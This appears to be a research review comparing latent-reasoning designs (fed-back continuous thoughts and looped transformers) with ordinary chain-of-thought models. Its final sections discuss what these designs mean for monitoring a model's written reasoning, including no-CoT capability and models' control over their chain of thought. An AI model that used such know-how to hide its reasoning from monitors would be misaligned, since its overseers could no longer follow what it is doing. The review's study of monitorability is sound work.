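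With three steps, both intermediate values appeared in the thoughts. With four or more, up to the 31 tested, only the last one or two did. The model had learned to skip most of the calculation, which is possible because the problems use remainders after division by 50. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so the steps before a multiplication by 10 hardly affect the result. A model can often get the answer from the last few numbers alone.

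This shortcut fails when the modulus is prime. With 53 in place of 50, multiplying by any number that isn't a multiple of 53 keeps different values different, so the answer still depends on everything before it. Liang and Pan found that with prime moduli, accuracy dropped and the intermediate values became faint or disappeared. CODI therefore stopped reasoning step by step on the problems that most required it. A larger model with more thoughts might do better, and CODI's training supervises only the state before the answer, so it doesn't teach the model to use one thought per step. Still, these experiments don't support the hope that feeding back hidden states will by itself lead a model to do long serial calculations.

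### Does reinforcement learning make the thoughts useful?

The models described so far all learned by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to use its vectors in ways that no written solution shows, but the first results are mixed. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, cites an experiment in which GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did not improve a Coconut-style model over its supervised version, because the latent steps contain no tokens whose probabilities GRPO could change. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* reports that reinforcement learning does work on its hybrid design, where the text around the latent steps provides tokens to adjust. It also reports that the latent phase is necessary, but that nearly all of its contribution comes from the first hidden-state transition. This resembles CODI's early intermediate values and gives little reason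 to expect more from longer latent chains.

Kshirsagar tested the largest model in this group, Qwen3-14B, on chess. He first trained it on 12,002 positions, each paired with a good move and a written explanation in five sections. He then replaced sections with continuous thoughts, as in Coconut, and applied reinforcement learning. The reward was lowest for an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate, and otherwise depended on how good the move was.

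Reinforcement learning raised the latent model's share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, and its false claims of checkmate disappeared. A version that reasoned in words made a similar gain, from 38% to 52%. The final nine-point difference is only slightly more than its standard error of about seven points, given 100 test positions. The latent model was also ahead before reinforcement learning, and it had been through training that the text model had not.

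To find out whether the thoughts were responsible, Kshirsagar interfered with them before and after reinforcement learning.

| What replaced the thoughts | What changed |
|---|---|
| One fixed vector for every position | No detectable change |
| Random noise of the same size | No detectable change |
| Nothing, with or without padding to the same length | Slightly fewer legal moves |
| Vectors of zeros | Legal moves fell to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after |

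A fixed vector contains no information about the board, so the model can't have been using its thoughts to work out the move. The collapse with zeros probably shows only that the model had never received such an input. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement comes from changes to the weights during training, which now produce better moves whatever fills the latent positions. This seems right for legality, which a model can judge from the board without looking ahead. Choosing a strong move is more likely to need a long calculation, and reinforcement learning didn't improve the model's ability to do that.

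### Adding a hidden state to the text

The most promising recent design keeps the words. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Bandwidth Transformer*, from a project at Microsoft, feed the last hidden state back together with the sampled token. The input at position $t$ is

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the top layer's hidden state at the previous position, $e_t$ is the new token's embedding, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ turns each number in the second part into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. The token thus controls how much of each component of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

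Wang and colleagues avoid training one position at a time by using the method described earlier, which guesses all the hidden states and then updates them together. The first pass over a training text uses no feedback and supplies the guess. The second gives each position the state that the first pass computed for the position before it, and a third does the same with the results of the second. In the earlier example of 96 layers and 4,096 tokens, three passes take 288 consecutive layer steps instead of 393,216. The team also used a single pass for the first three-quarters of training. When they used no more than two passes, the model became unstable when it ran for longer than in training, but using three passes for 3% of the batches fixed this.

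Three passes nearly match exact feedback. On four mathematics solutions averaging 420 tokens, they gave the same most likely next token as step-by-step generation at 99.88% of positions. This makes the design practical, but it also suggests that the model isn't using feedback for long chains of unwritten reasoning, because with three passes a hidden state can influence only the next two positions through the feedback channel. The channel seems to help by carrying richer information over short distances, while text still carries the longer chains. Wang and colleagues note that feedback lets more information pass between steps but doesn't increase the order of serial depth.

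They trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, instruction-tuned them, and compared them with ordinary transformers. The table shows the version that used the most training compute. This version can read the prompt once, like an ordinary model, or twice, so that it also uses feedback when processing the prompt. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored by whether at least one of three attempts works.

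| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Feedback, 400 billion tokens | Feedback, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 50.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 41.9% | 41.4% | 42.3% |

With the same data, feedback improved every score, by about two points on average when the model read the prompt once. But the extra passes raised the training compute to the equivalent of 600 billion tokens. Interpolating between the two ordinary models suggests that one trained on 600 billion tokens would score about 69%, 47%, 47% and 41%. The feedback model beats that estimate by less than one point on average, or by about two if it reads the prompt twice. Chance could explain some of these differences, since MATH-500 has only 500 problems.

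Before instruction tuning, the feedback model often wrote shorter solutions when it used the extra channel, which is some sign that the hidden state can replace words. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the tuning examples came from ordinary text reasoning, so the model learned to write everything out again. They did not try reinforcement learning, in which the model would train on its own solutions and might learn to leave steps unwritten.

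### Is feedback better than a bigger model?

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since tested the design as a rival to their own in *Attention Latent Feedback*. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The models had 1.6 to 4.0 billion parameters, of which each token used 61 to 162 million. The kind of feedback Wang's team proposed lowered the prediction error at all three sizes. It also raised the largest model's average on 17 tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics from 45.1% to 46.3%.

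For the smallest model, the gain was equivalent to training on 1.18 times as much data. But running two passes during the last quarter of training used about 1.25 times as much compute overall, so an ordinary model could have reached the same level with less compute by training on more text. The rival design, in which every layer can read the deeper layers at the previous position, gave a gain equivalent to 1.38 times the data for about the same extra compute. Even this design had no clear advantage over using the compute to train a larger ordinary model. Feedback therefore makes most sense when a developer has run out of good data or has to keep the model small. A company that serves a model to many users has a reason to keep it small, since it pays for training once but for inference with every answer.

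Xiong and colleagues also found a practical problem with the original design. A deployed model alternates between reading a user's messages, usually without feedback, and writing replies with feedback. Wang's team had prepared their model for this by leaving out the feedback at the beginning of some training texts. In the replication, this precaution removed most of the improvement in prediction, but without it the model did worse than an ordinary transformer in a test that switched between the two modes. Xiong's own design didn't need the precaution. The result needs independent confirmation, because Xiong's team was promoting its own method and may not have gotten the best out of Wang's, and because the models in the replication use far fewer parameters per token than Wang's.

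The bandwidth argument leaves open which layer is best to feed back, and in these experiments it was one slightly below the top. In a model with eight blocks of layers, feeding back the output of the seventh worked best, and in a model with ten, the eighth. When each layer could read from different depths at the previous position, most used outputs from their own depth or slightly above. Averaging the four nearest outputs kept about 90% of the benefit. Most of the gain in these models came from moving results down by a layer or two, rather than from returning finished results to the bottom of the stack for another full pass, as the bandwidth argument proposes.

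### How strong was the competition?

The table shows the main comparisons. The feedback model also writes its reasoning in text, so its latent score is for text reasoning with a hidden state added.

| Design | Model size | Task | Text score | Latent score | Inference cost compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 124 million | GSM8K | 42.9% | 34.1% | About a third of the tokens |
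| Coconut | 124 million | ProsQA | 77.5% | 97.0% | Thoughts replace the written steps |
| CODI | 1 billion | GSM8K | 61.7% | 55.6% | Thoughts replace the written steps |
| Full-bandwidth | 1 billion | GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.7% | Under 1% more per token |
| Full-bandwidth | 1 billion | HumanEval | 44.9% | 46.4% | Under 1% more per token |
| Chess model | 14 billion | Legal moves | 52% | 61% | Thoughts replace written sections |

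The text models in the Coconut and CODI comparisons were weak baselines. They learned to write the short formulas in their training examples, with no checking or backtracking. The ordinary one-billion-parameter model that Wang's team trained scored 68.4% on GSM8K, higher than any model in Cui's comparison, including the text models. Its training data was different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a small model can evidently do better in text than those baselines did. The comparisons also lack a text model trained to use as few steps as the latent one, so they don't show which method is more accurate at the same number of steps. But they may also understate what latent reasoning can do, because Coconut and CODI learned their vectors in a brief fine-tuning run, and the full-bandwidth results suggest that a model uses fed-back states better when pretraining includes them.

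None of these results comes from a model like the reasoning models that companies now sell. The chess model is the largest, but it was tested on a narrow task, and the content of its thoughts made no difference. The full-bandwidth models had the most thorough training, but they have one billion parameters and were not trained with reinforcement learning. Their solutions run to a few hundred tokens, whereas current reasoning models write many thousands. Over a longer solution, feeding back hidden states could save more words, but the states would also have more chances to drift. The most informative next experiment would be to give the same long course of reinforcement learning to a full-bandwidth model and an ordinary model that uses the same amount of compute, and see whether the full-bandwidth model learns to write less without losing accuracy.

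## How have looped models performed against ordinary transformers?

Looped models have had far more training than any model that feeds back continuous thoughts. The largest have billions of parameters and were trained on trillions of tokens. However, looping adds computation without adding parameters, so a looped model can beat an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters but lose to one that uses the same amount of computation.

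### What happens on the second pass

Suppose a 32-layer model runs all its layers twice before it samples a token. The second pass uses the same weights, but layer 1 receives the hidden states that layer 32 produced in the first pass. In the earlier example, where layer 30 works out the number 408, layer 1 could start using 408 on the second pass, before the model has written anything.

Each pass stores its own entries in the key-value cache, so the cache is as large as that of a 64-layer model. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which loops its 22 layers in this way, tried sharing one set of entries between the two passes. This halved the cache, but the model did worse. The extra memory becomes a serious problem with many loops. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, calculated that a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can serve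 105 conversations of about 4,000 tokens at once with an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter model, but only 16 if the model runs its middle layers eight times.

### Three fair comparisons

An equal-parameter comparison tests a looped model that runs 32 layers twice against an ordinary model that runs 32 layers once. The ordinary model stores the same number of weights but does about half as much work per token. An equal-depth comparison uses an ordinary model with 64 separate layers, which does about the same work per token as the looped model but stores about twice as many weights. For an equal-compute comparison, researchers can use the 64-layer model again or train the ordinary 32-layer model on twice as much text.

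Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much a repeated layer is worth compared with a new one. They trained 116 small models that all applied 20 layers per token, but stored fewer separate layers the more they looped. They then fitted the validation loss $L$ to

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ the number inside it, $r$ the number of passes and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repeating it would add nothing. The estimate was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Two passes therefore multiply the value of the looped layers by $2^{0.46}$, or 1.38. Four passes multiply it by 1.89 and eight by 2.60,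 while the computation in those layers rises two, four and eight times.

By this estimate, the 32-layer model looped twice is worth about 44 ordinary layers.

| What is equal | Ordinary rival | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 layers, run once | Looped model |
| Effective depth and compute per token | 64 separate layers | Ordinary model |
| Training compute | 32 layers, run once, trained on twice the text | Ordinary model, while good text is plentiful |

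The last row depends on how much text the developers have. According to the curve that Schwethelm's team fitted to ordinary models, doubling the training text of a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens would lower its loss by about 0.08. A second pass through all its layers would lower the loss by only about 0.04. But each doubling of the text helps less than the one before, so looping becomes more attractive when good text runs out.

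*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) studied that situation. It trained small models on limited data and tested them on BLiMP, which measures how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Ordinary models with 12, 24 and 48 layers scored 75.2%, 73.8% and 70.8%. Their training loss kept falling, so the deeper models were apparently memorising their data. A looped model with 97 million parameters and the same inference compute as the 48-layer model scored 76.2%.

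The figure of 1.38 has also appeared in speculation about OpenAI's Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a comment that a looped model with 10 trillion parameters might perform like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion. This is correct only if every layer loops and the result, which comes from models with at most 1.1 billion parameters, still holds at 10 trillion. In the two-pass design that Schwethelm's team tested, four of the 12 stored layers ran only once. The whole model was therefore equivalent to an ordinary one with about 15 layers, or 1.25 times its size, but used as much computation as one with 20.

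The value of a loop also depends on how developers build and train it. When Schwethelm and colleagues kept two parallel versions of the hidden state and mixed them between loops, $\varphi$ rose to 0.65, which would make the 32-layer example worth about 50 layers. When they used truncated backpropagation to reduce the resources needed for training, $\varphi$ fell to 0.38. The 0.65 figure may be somewhat too high, because they didn't give the ordinary models the parallel states.

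### Huginn, Ouro and Loopie

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. In training, it ran the middle four of its eight layers 32 times on average and the other four once, which comes to about 132 layers per token. That is 16.5 times the eight layers it stores, so if the layers are the same size, a fair comparison is an ordinary model with at most about 58 billion parameters, which would use similar compute per token. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* for a comparison with a 112-billion-parameter model (3.5 × 32), but that overstates Huginn's compute because only half of its layers repeat. Even a 58-billion-parameter model would be a much stronger baseline than another 3.5-billion-parameter model.

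Extra loops helped Huginn. Raschka reports that its HellaSwag score levelled off after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming scores kept rising. But some of the extra loops only made up for Huginn's weak performance with a single loop. *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that with one loop Huginn scored 34.9% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, while its ordinary transformer counterpart scored 46.4%.

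Ouro, from ByteDance, runs all its layers four times. It has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) describes it as competitive with ordinary models several times larger. That is impressive for the memory it uses but roughly what we would expect for the compute, since four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion.

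Of the three models, Loopie, released in July 2026, was the first designed to outperform an ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of compute. The larger version has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and runs its 27 layers twice. Its developers pretrained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, continued with 2 trillion tokens of worked questions and answers, and then applied reinforcement learning.

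For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained an ordinary model with the same design as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Both models were trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie's average score on eight tests was lower at first, but it passed the ordinary model's after about 600 billion tokens and stayed higher. Looped models also did better in all four of the team's smaller comparisons, in which the ordinary models had between 0.15 and 1 billion parameters.

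However, the team matched the models by the time each training update took. By their formula, Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token. It keeps up because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory during training and lets each chip process twice as much text at once. The result therefore partly reflects more efficient use of chips during training, and the finished model still does the extra arithmetic for each token when it answers questions.

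The table shows scores that Gao's team measured for finished reasoning models, all of which write a chain of thought. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | MMLU | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 69.1% | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B, four passes | 82.7% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Loopie-6B, two passes | 78.4% | 80.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary | 85.8% | 90.1% | 83.8% |
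| Loopie-20B, two passes | 81.3% | 92.1% | 83.8% |

Loopie-20B matches the ordinary Qwen model in mathematics and trails it in knowledge. Qwen's developers pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as were used for Loopie-20B, so looping may have little to do with the difference in knowledge. The two models were also trained differently after pretraining. These scores show that a looped model can reason well in text, but the controlled comparison on 800 billion tokens is better evidence about the effect of looping.

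Loopie also runs each layer twice before moving to the next, so a result from the upper layers, such as 408, can't return to the lower ones within a token. In a smaller Loopie model, this order began to outperform repeating the whole stack after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Loopie therefore adds serial depth but not the wider channel from top to bottom that the bandwidth argument supports.

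### Why Loopie's type of model suits looping

Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Adding experts adds parameters but barely changes the computation per token, so developers can use extra experts to replace the parameters that a looped model gives up.

*SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, systematically compared looped models with ordinary transformers of similar size and compute per token. It ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the model narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the parameter count, while keeping the cache about the same size. The looped models, which had up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings, needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss as ordinary ones. This is the strongest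 evidence for looping from such matched comparisons, though the saving is modest.

*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) is less favourable to looping. At equal training compute, looping made models without experts worse. Looped models with experts did slightly better than ordinary models without them, averaging 37.1% against 36.9% on a set of tests, but when both had experts, the ordinary model improved faster as compute grew. The models are much smaller than those in *SMELT* and don't make up for the loop in the same way, so both results may be right. Looping seems to help at equal compute only if developers redesign the rest of the model around it.

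### Do larger models use fewer loops?

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says in a research summary that loop counts have fallen as models have grown, citing Huginn with 32 loops, Ouro with four and Loopie with two. The post's author had an AI model write the summary and had not read most of the papers. The three counts are correct, but they follow the models' dates more closely than their sizes, since Huginn is larger than Ouro. Nanbeige also uses two loops, though it has only 3 billion parameters.

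Ladhak's team at Nvidia has since trained a looped model with 30 billion parameters, making it larger than Loopie, which the summary calls the largest to date. The Nvidia model can run between one and four loops, and the team also trained a smaller version with 4 billion parameters. Both models have 52 layers and repeat only the middle 24, so two loops take about 1.5 times as much computation as one, and four take about 2.4 times as much.

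Most looped models, including Huginn, do badly when they run only one loop. To avoid this, Ladhak and colleagues trained with a single loop for the first three-quarters of the training text, then mixed different loop counts into each update. This raised the training compute by about 16%. Averaged over ten tests, the 4-billion-parameter model running one loop scored 0.5 points below an ordinary model trained on the same data, and the larger model scored one point above its counterpart. Running four loops instead of one added 7.3 points for the smaller model and 4.8 for the larger. The second loop produced 79% of the smaller model's gain, and the second and third together produced 96%.

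Other studies also find that the first extra pass brings the largest gain. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits its results with a formula in which the value of looping approaches a fixed limit. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) does the same, multiplying a model's effective number of parameters after $T$ loops by

$$g(T) = \exp\left[c\left(1 - T^{-(p+q)}\right)\right],$$

where $c$, $p$ and $q$ are fitted constants. One loop gives a multiplier of 1, and no number of loops can raise it above $e^c$. This predicted the results of held-out loop counts better than a power law like $r^{0.46}$, which never stops growing. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that their own formula applies only before the gains level off.

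These results don't imply that larger models benefit less from looping. *How to Loop Your Transformer* found that the benefits persisted as its models grew, although very large loop counts eventually made performance worse. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) found that nine loops worked best for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising average accuracy from 42.4% to 47.7%. But the ordinary model it used for comparison was the same size and so needed only about a ninth of the computation. Gao's team chose two loops because a third or fourth would have helped less than using the same compute for more layers, width or data.

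The efficient number of loops for a large model currently seems to be between two and four, with most of the evidence at the lower end. That adds too little serial depth to replace a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, and all the finished looped models in the table above still write a chain of thought.

### Why loops help reasoning more than knowledge

A model stores facts mostly in its weights. A second pass adds no weights, so it can't add facts, but it can give the model more steps to combine the facts it has. For example, to name the birthplace of a novel's author, the model must first identify the author and then recall where that person was born. A second pass could help if the layers that recall birthplaces come before those that identify the author.

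A 2025 paper on "virtual logic depth", which Raschka discusses, tested memorisation and reasoning separately. With the number of parameters fixed, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary language tests. Allowing up to three loops lowered prediction error on mathematics from 2.16 to 1.69 bits per byte, or by 22%. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 47.7% to 50.1%, but allowing more loops lowered it slightly. An ordinary model with the same compute as the looped one did better on common sense and worse on mathematics. The researchers then gave the looped model memory banks, extra learned vectors that it can look up. These closed part of the gap in common sense and improved mathematics by a further 4.2%. Because memory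 banks add storage, this supports the view that the looped model was short of space for facts.

Ladhak's 4-billion-parameter model also gained most in mathematics, with 11.8 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500. But the larger model gained most on MMLU-Pro, which tests reasoning and knowledge across many academic subjects, where it improved by 7.5 points. Extra passes may help a model apply its stored knowledge to harder questions, even if they don't add to that knowledge.

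At equal compute, the evidence that looping hurts factual recall is stronger than the evidence that it helps reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found that ordinary models recalled facts best at every training budget, and that the gap generally grew with the number of loops. When the facts were in a passage given to the model, two or four loops did about as well as none. On arithmetic word problems and simple reasoning tasks, looped and ordinary models differed no more than repeated runs of the same model did. The models in the study were small and were trained on general educational web pages, so they may have been too weak at reasoning for an advantage to appear.

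### Adding loops to a finished model

Pretraining a looped model is expensive, so researchers have tried adding loops to existing models. The cheapest method runs a block of middle layers twice without changing any weights. This may work because each layer makes only a small adjustment to the hidden state, so the block's output resembles the input it was trained on. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, a team led by Chen showed in 2026, across nine kinds of model, that the best block to repeat begins a little before the middle of the stack and ends a little after it.

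Such a loop gave a larger reasoning model little benefit. Sukthanker and Cameron repeated nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, which increased the computation per token by about 25%. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither change was statistically significant. Briefly training the model with the same loop didn't help either. The larger Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long to run as the looped model and scored significantly higher on MATH-500.

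They also added loops to base models while fine-tuning them to reason. For each looped model, they trained a matching model in the same way but without the loop.

| Model | Tests | Twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, longer training | Harder tests added | 59.7% | 59.7% |
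| Qwen3.5-9B, longer training | Harder tests added | 67.6% | 66.3% |

Only the smallest model gained. The larger ones still had room to improve on the harder tests, where the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points above the 4-billion one. *RecurTrace* (2026) similarly reports that plain looping slightly increased the prediction error of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Giving each loop access to a memory of earlier loops turned this into a small improvement.

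But the pattern doesn't hold for every method. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) changed how information passes between loops in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. At twice the compute, its looped models improved on every test at all three sizes. Sukthanker and Cameron's loops added only a quarter to the compute per token, and they trained most of their looped models on less than half a billion tokens. By their count, earlier conversions that clearly worked usually needed about 50 billion tokens or more. A large model may need more training than they provided to make use of a second pass.

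### Are extra loops better than extra words?

For latent reasoning to replace written reasoning, a looped model must outperform an ordinary model that uses the same computation to write more. For example, if looping raises the number of layers applied per token from 24 to 30, the looped model can write 8,000 tokens with the computation an ordinary model needs for 10,000. A fair comparison would test the looped model's answers at 8,000 tokens against the ordinary model's at 10,000.

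Sukthanker and Cameron ran this test on the models they had fine-tuned. They gave the ordinary version of each model between half and twice the usual number of tokens, then compared the looped model with the ordinary version's best result that used no more compute. The 0.8-billion-parameter looped model reached 48.0% accuracy, against 45.1% for the ordinary version. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, looped and ordinary models were about equally accurate for the same compute.

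The small looped model beat a weak alternative. Its ordinary counterpart gained less than one point from a larger token limit, because it often repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers made the counterpart stop reasoning 512 tokens before the limit and write an answer, its accuracy rose from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than looping had brought. The looped model still led by 2.5 points when both models followed this rule, and by about four points when both also had three times as much fine-tuning data. The advantage is therefore real, but it was measured in a model too small to make good use of a longer chain of thought.

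An earlier study that Sukthanker and Cameron cite also found that adding a fixed number of loops did worse than ordinary reasoning at equal inference compute. Looping only on some tokens gave better results. This makes sense because most tokens in a reasoning trace are already nearly certain, so a second pass over them is wasted. In *RecurTrace*, the model controls when to stop looping, and its accuracy peaked at an average of 2.8 loops and declined with more.

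In all these tests, researchers added the loops after pretraining. No published study seems to have made the same comparison with a large model that learned to loop during pretraining, where loops work best. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares loops with extra layers and extra "thought" positions, but it equalises training compute, and the thought positions contain no written reasoning. Ladhak and colleagues come closer to a practical test with Koi-4B, a reasoning model. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rises from an estimated 18 with one loop to 29 with four. To find out whether loops are the better use of compute, researchers would need to train a one-loop version to use extra reasoning tokens and a four-loop version to use its loops, then run both with the same amount of compute.

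## What have AI companies adopted, and what does that show?

Companies test designs at a scale that few outside researchers can afford, so their choices are evidence about what works. The Chinese company Z.ai has announced that its flagship commercial model, GLM-5.4, is a looped transformer. According to an unconfirmed press report, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is one too.

### What is known about Astra

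On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim writes that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that The Information compared the method to Huginn's. If the comparison is accurate, Astra repeats layers before each token but carries no extra hidden state from one token to the next.

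Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's statement.

| Claim about Astra | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
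| It writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors | OpenAI's public statement |
| It repeats some of its layers | The Information, from an anonymous source |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the chain of thought readable | The Information |
| It uses three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* |

Pachocki's statement sets an upper limit on Astra's depth but not on its number of loops. OpenAI has not published how many layers GPT-4 has, but Astral Codex Ten, a blog by a co-author of *AI 2027*, supposes 120 for illustration. On that assumption, Astra could apply up to 240 layers to each token. It might run 60 layers four times or 120 layers twice, but an ordinary model with 240 separate layers would fit the statement equally well.

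Astra still reasons in text, however many loops it uses. OpenAI said it was deploying the model with additional monitoring of its chain of thought, which would be pointless if the loops had replaced reasoning in text.

### How Z.ai converted a finished model

Z.ai has disclosed much more about GLM-5.4, which it released to subscribers in November 2026. According to a 2026 report by the Russian technology site iXBT, the company adapted GLM-5, a finished model with 750 billion parameters, to run 28 of its layers twice, so that the second pass refines the results of the first.

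Z.ai says it chose conversion because looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers at equal compute. In a controlled comparison with a 30-billion-parameter model, conversion noticeably improved performance for about 10% more total training compute. The company says the largest gains were in mathematics, scientific reasoning and tasks with long inputs.

Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting one. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Z.ai's result, because they compared two ways to make a looped model, while Z.ai compared looped models with ordinary ones. Z.ai's result is harder to reconcile with Loopie, which beat an ordinary model after the same training time. Loopie's developers had redesigned the rest of the model around the loop, which may explain the difference.

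Sukthanker and Cameron found no benefit from adding loops to models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, but they trained most of their looped models on less than half a billion tokens. For a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, 10% more training would be hundreds of times that amount. Z.ai's result is therefore some evidence that large models can learn to use a second pass if developers train them for long enough.

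Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 also used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, because the loops did part of the work. Whether this saves computation depends on how many layers the model has. If GLM-5 had 100 layers of equal size, running 28 of them twice would increase the computation per token by 28%. With 14% fewer tokens, the total would be 1.28 × 0.86 = 1.10 times what it was before, and with 10% fewer it would be 1.15 times. Even with 14% fewer tokens, the total would fall only if the model had more than about 170 layers. With fewer layers, the loop would have to improve the answers to be worth the extra computation.

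Z.ai says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Looping is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Even if the model ran every layer twice, and the second pass were as useful as a new layer, its 750 billion parameters would be equivalent to only 1.5 trillion. The rest would have to come from better training, or from a comparison with models that use their parameters less efficiently. As of 23 November, Z.ai had published neither full benchmark results nor the model's weights, so nobody outside the company could check the claim.

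The developers acknowledge that GLM-5.4 sometimes spends too long reasoning and checking its work. Passing through 28 layers twice has evidently not removed its tendency to write long chains of thought.

### Are models getting better at reasoning without writing?

Ordinary transformers also reason in their hidden states, within each forward pass. If they are getting better at this, latent reasoning may be advancing without any new architecture. Researchers track this ability through no-CoT capability, which is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning first.

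Redwood Research measured this on a set of easy mathematics problems and expressed the result as a time horizon. A model with a no-CoT horizon of four minutes solves half of the problems that take a person four minutes. The human times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates for the median AIME participant, so the horizons are approximate. Comparisons between models should be more reliable, because the same estimates apply to all of them.

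OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined what changes a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. It found that this ability improves when the base model has lower perplexity and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data instead increased models' control over what they write in their chain of thought.

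A model with lower perplexity predicts text better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models on the company's main evaluation dataset. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. That number fell to 2.5 for GPT-4 and has since fallen to about 2.2 or lower.

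In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that models with lower base perplexity can do more without a chain of thought after fine-tuning. A likely reason is that human writing often leaves out steps, which a model must work out internally to predict what comes next.

### Separating architecture from general improvement

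A new looped model usually differs from its predecessor in more than its loops. It may have had better data and more training, which lower its perplexity, so if its no-CoT capability rises, the loops may not be the reason.

Comparing models with the same perplexity can separate the effect of a looped architecture from the effect of better prediction. Suppose ordinary models with a log-perplexity of 0.8 have a no-CoT horizon of four minutes, while a looped model with the same perplexity has a horizon of six. Better prediction can't explain the extra two minutes, so they probably come from the architecture. If the looped model's horizon were also four minutes, looping would have helped only as much as any other change that improved prediction equally.

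However, comparing models at equal perplexity can understate the benefit of looping, because extra passes also lower perplexity, as Schwethelm's experiments showed. To measure the full effect, a developer would have to train the same model on the same text with and without loops. OpenAI could do this for a model like Astra, but outsiders can't.

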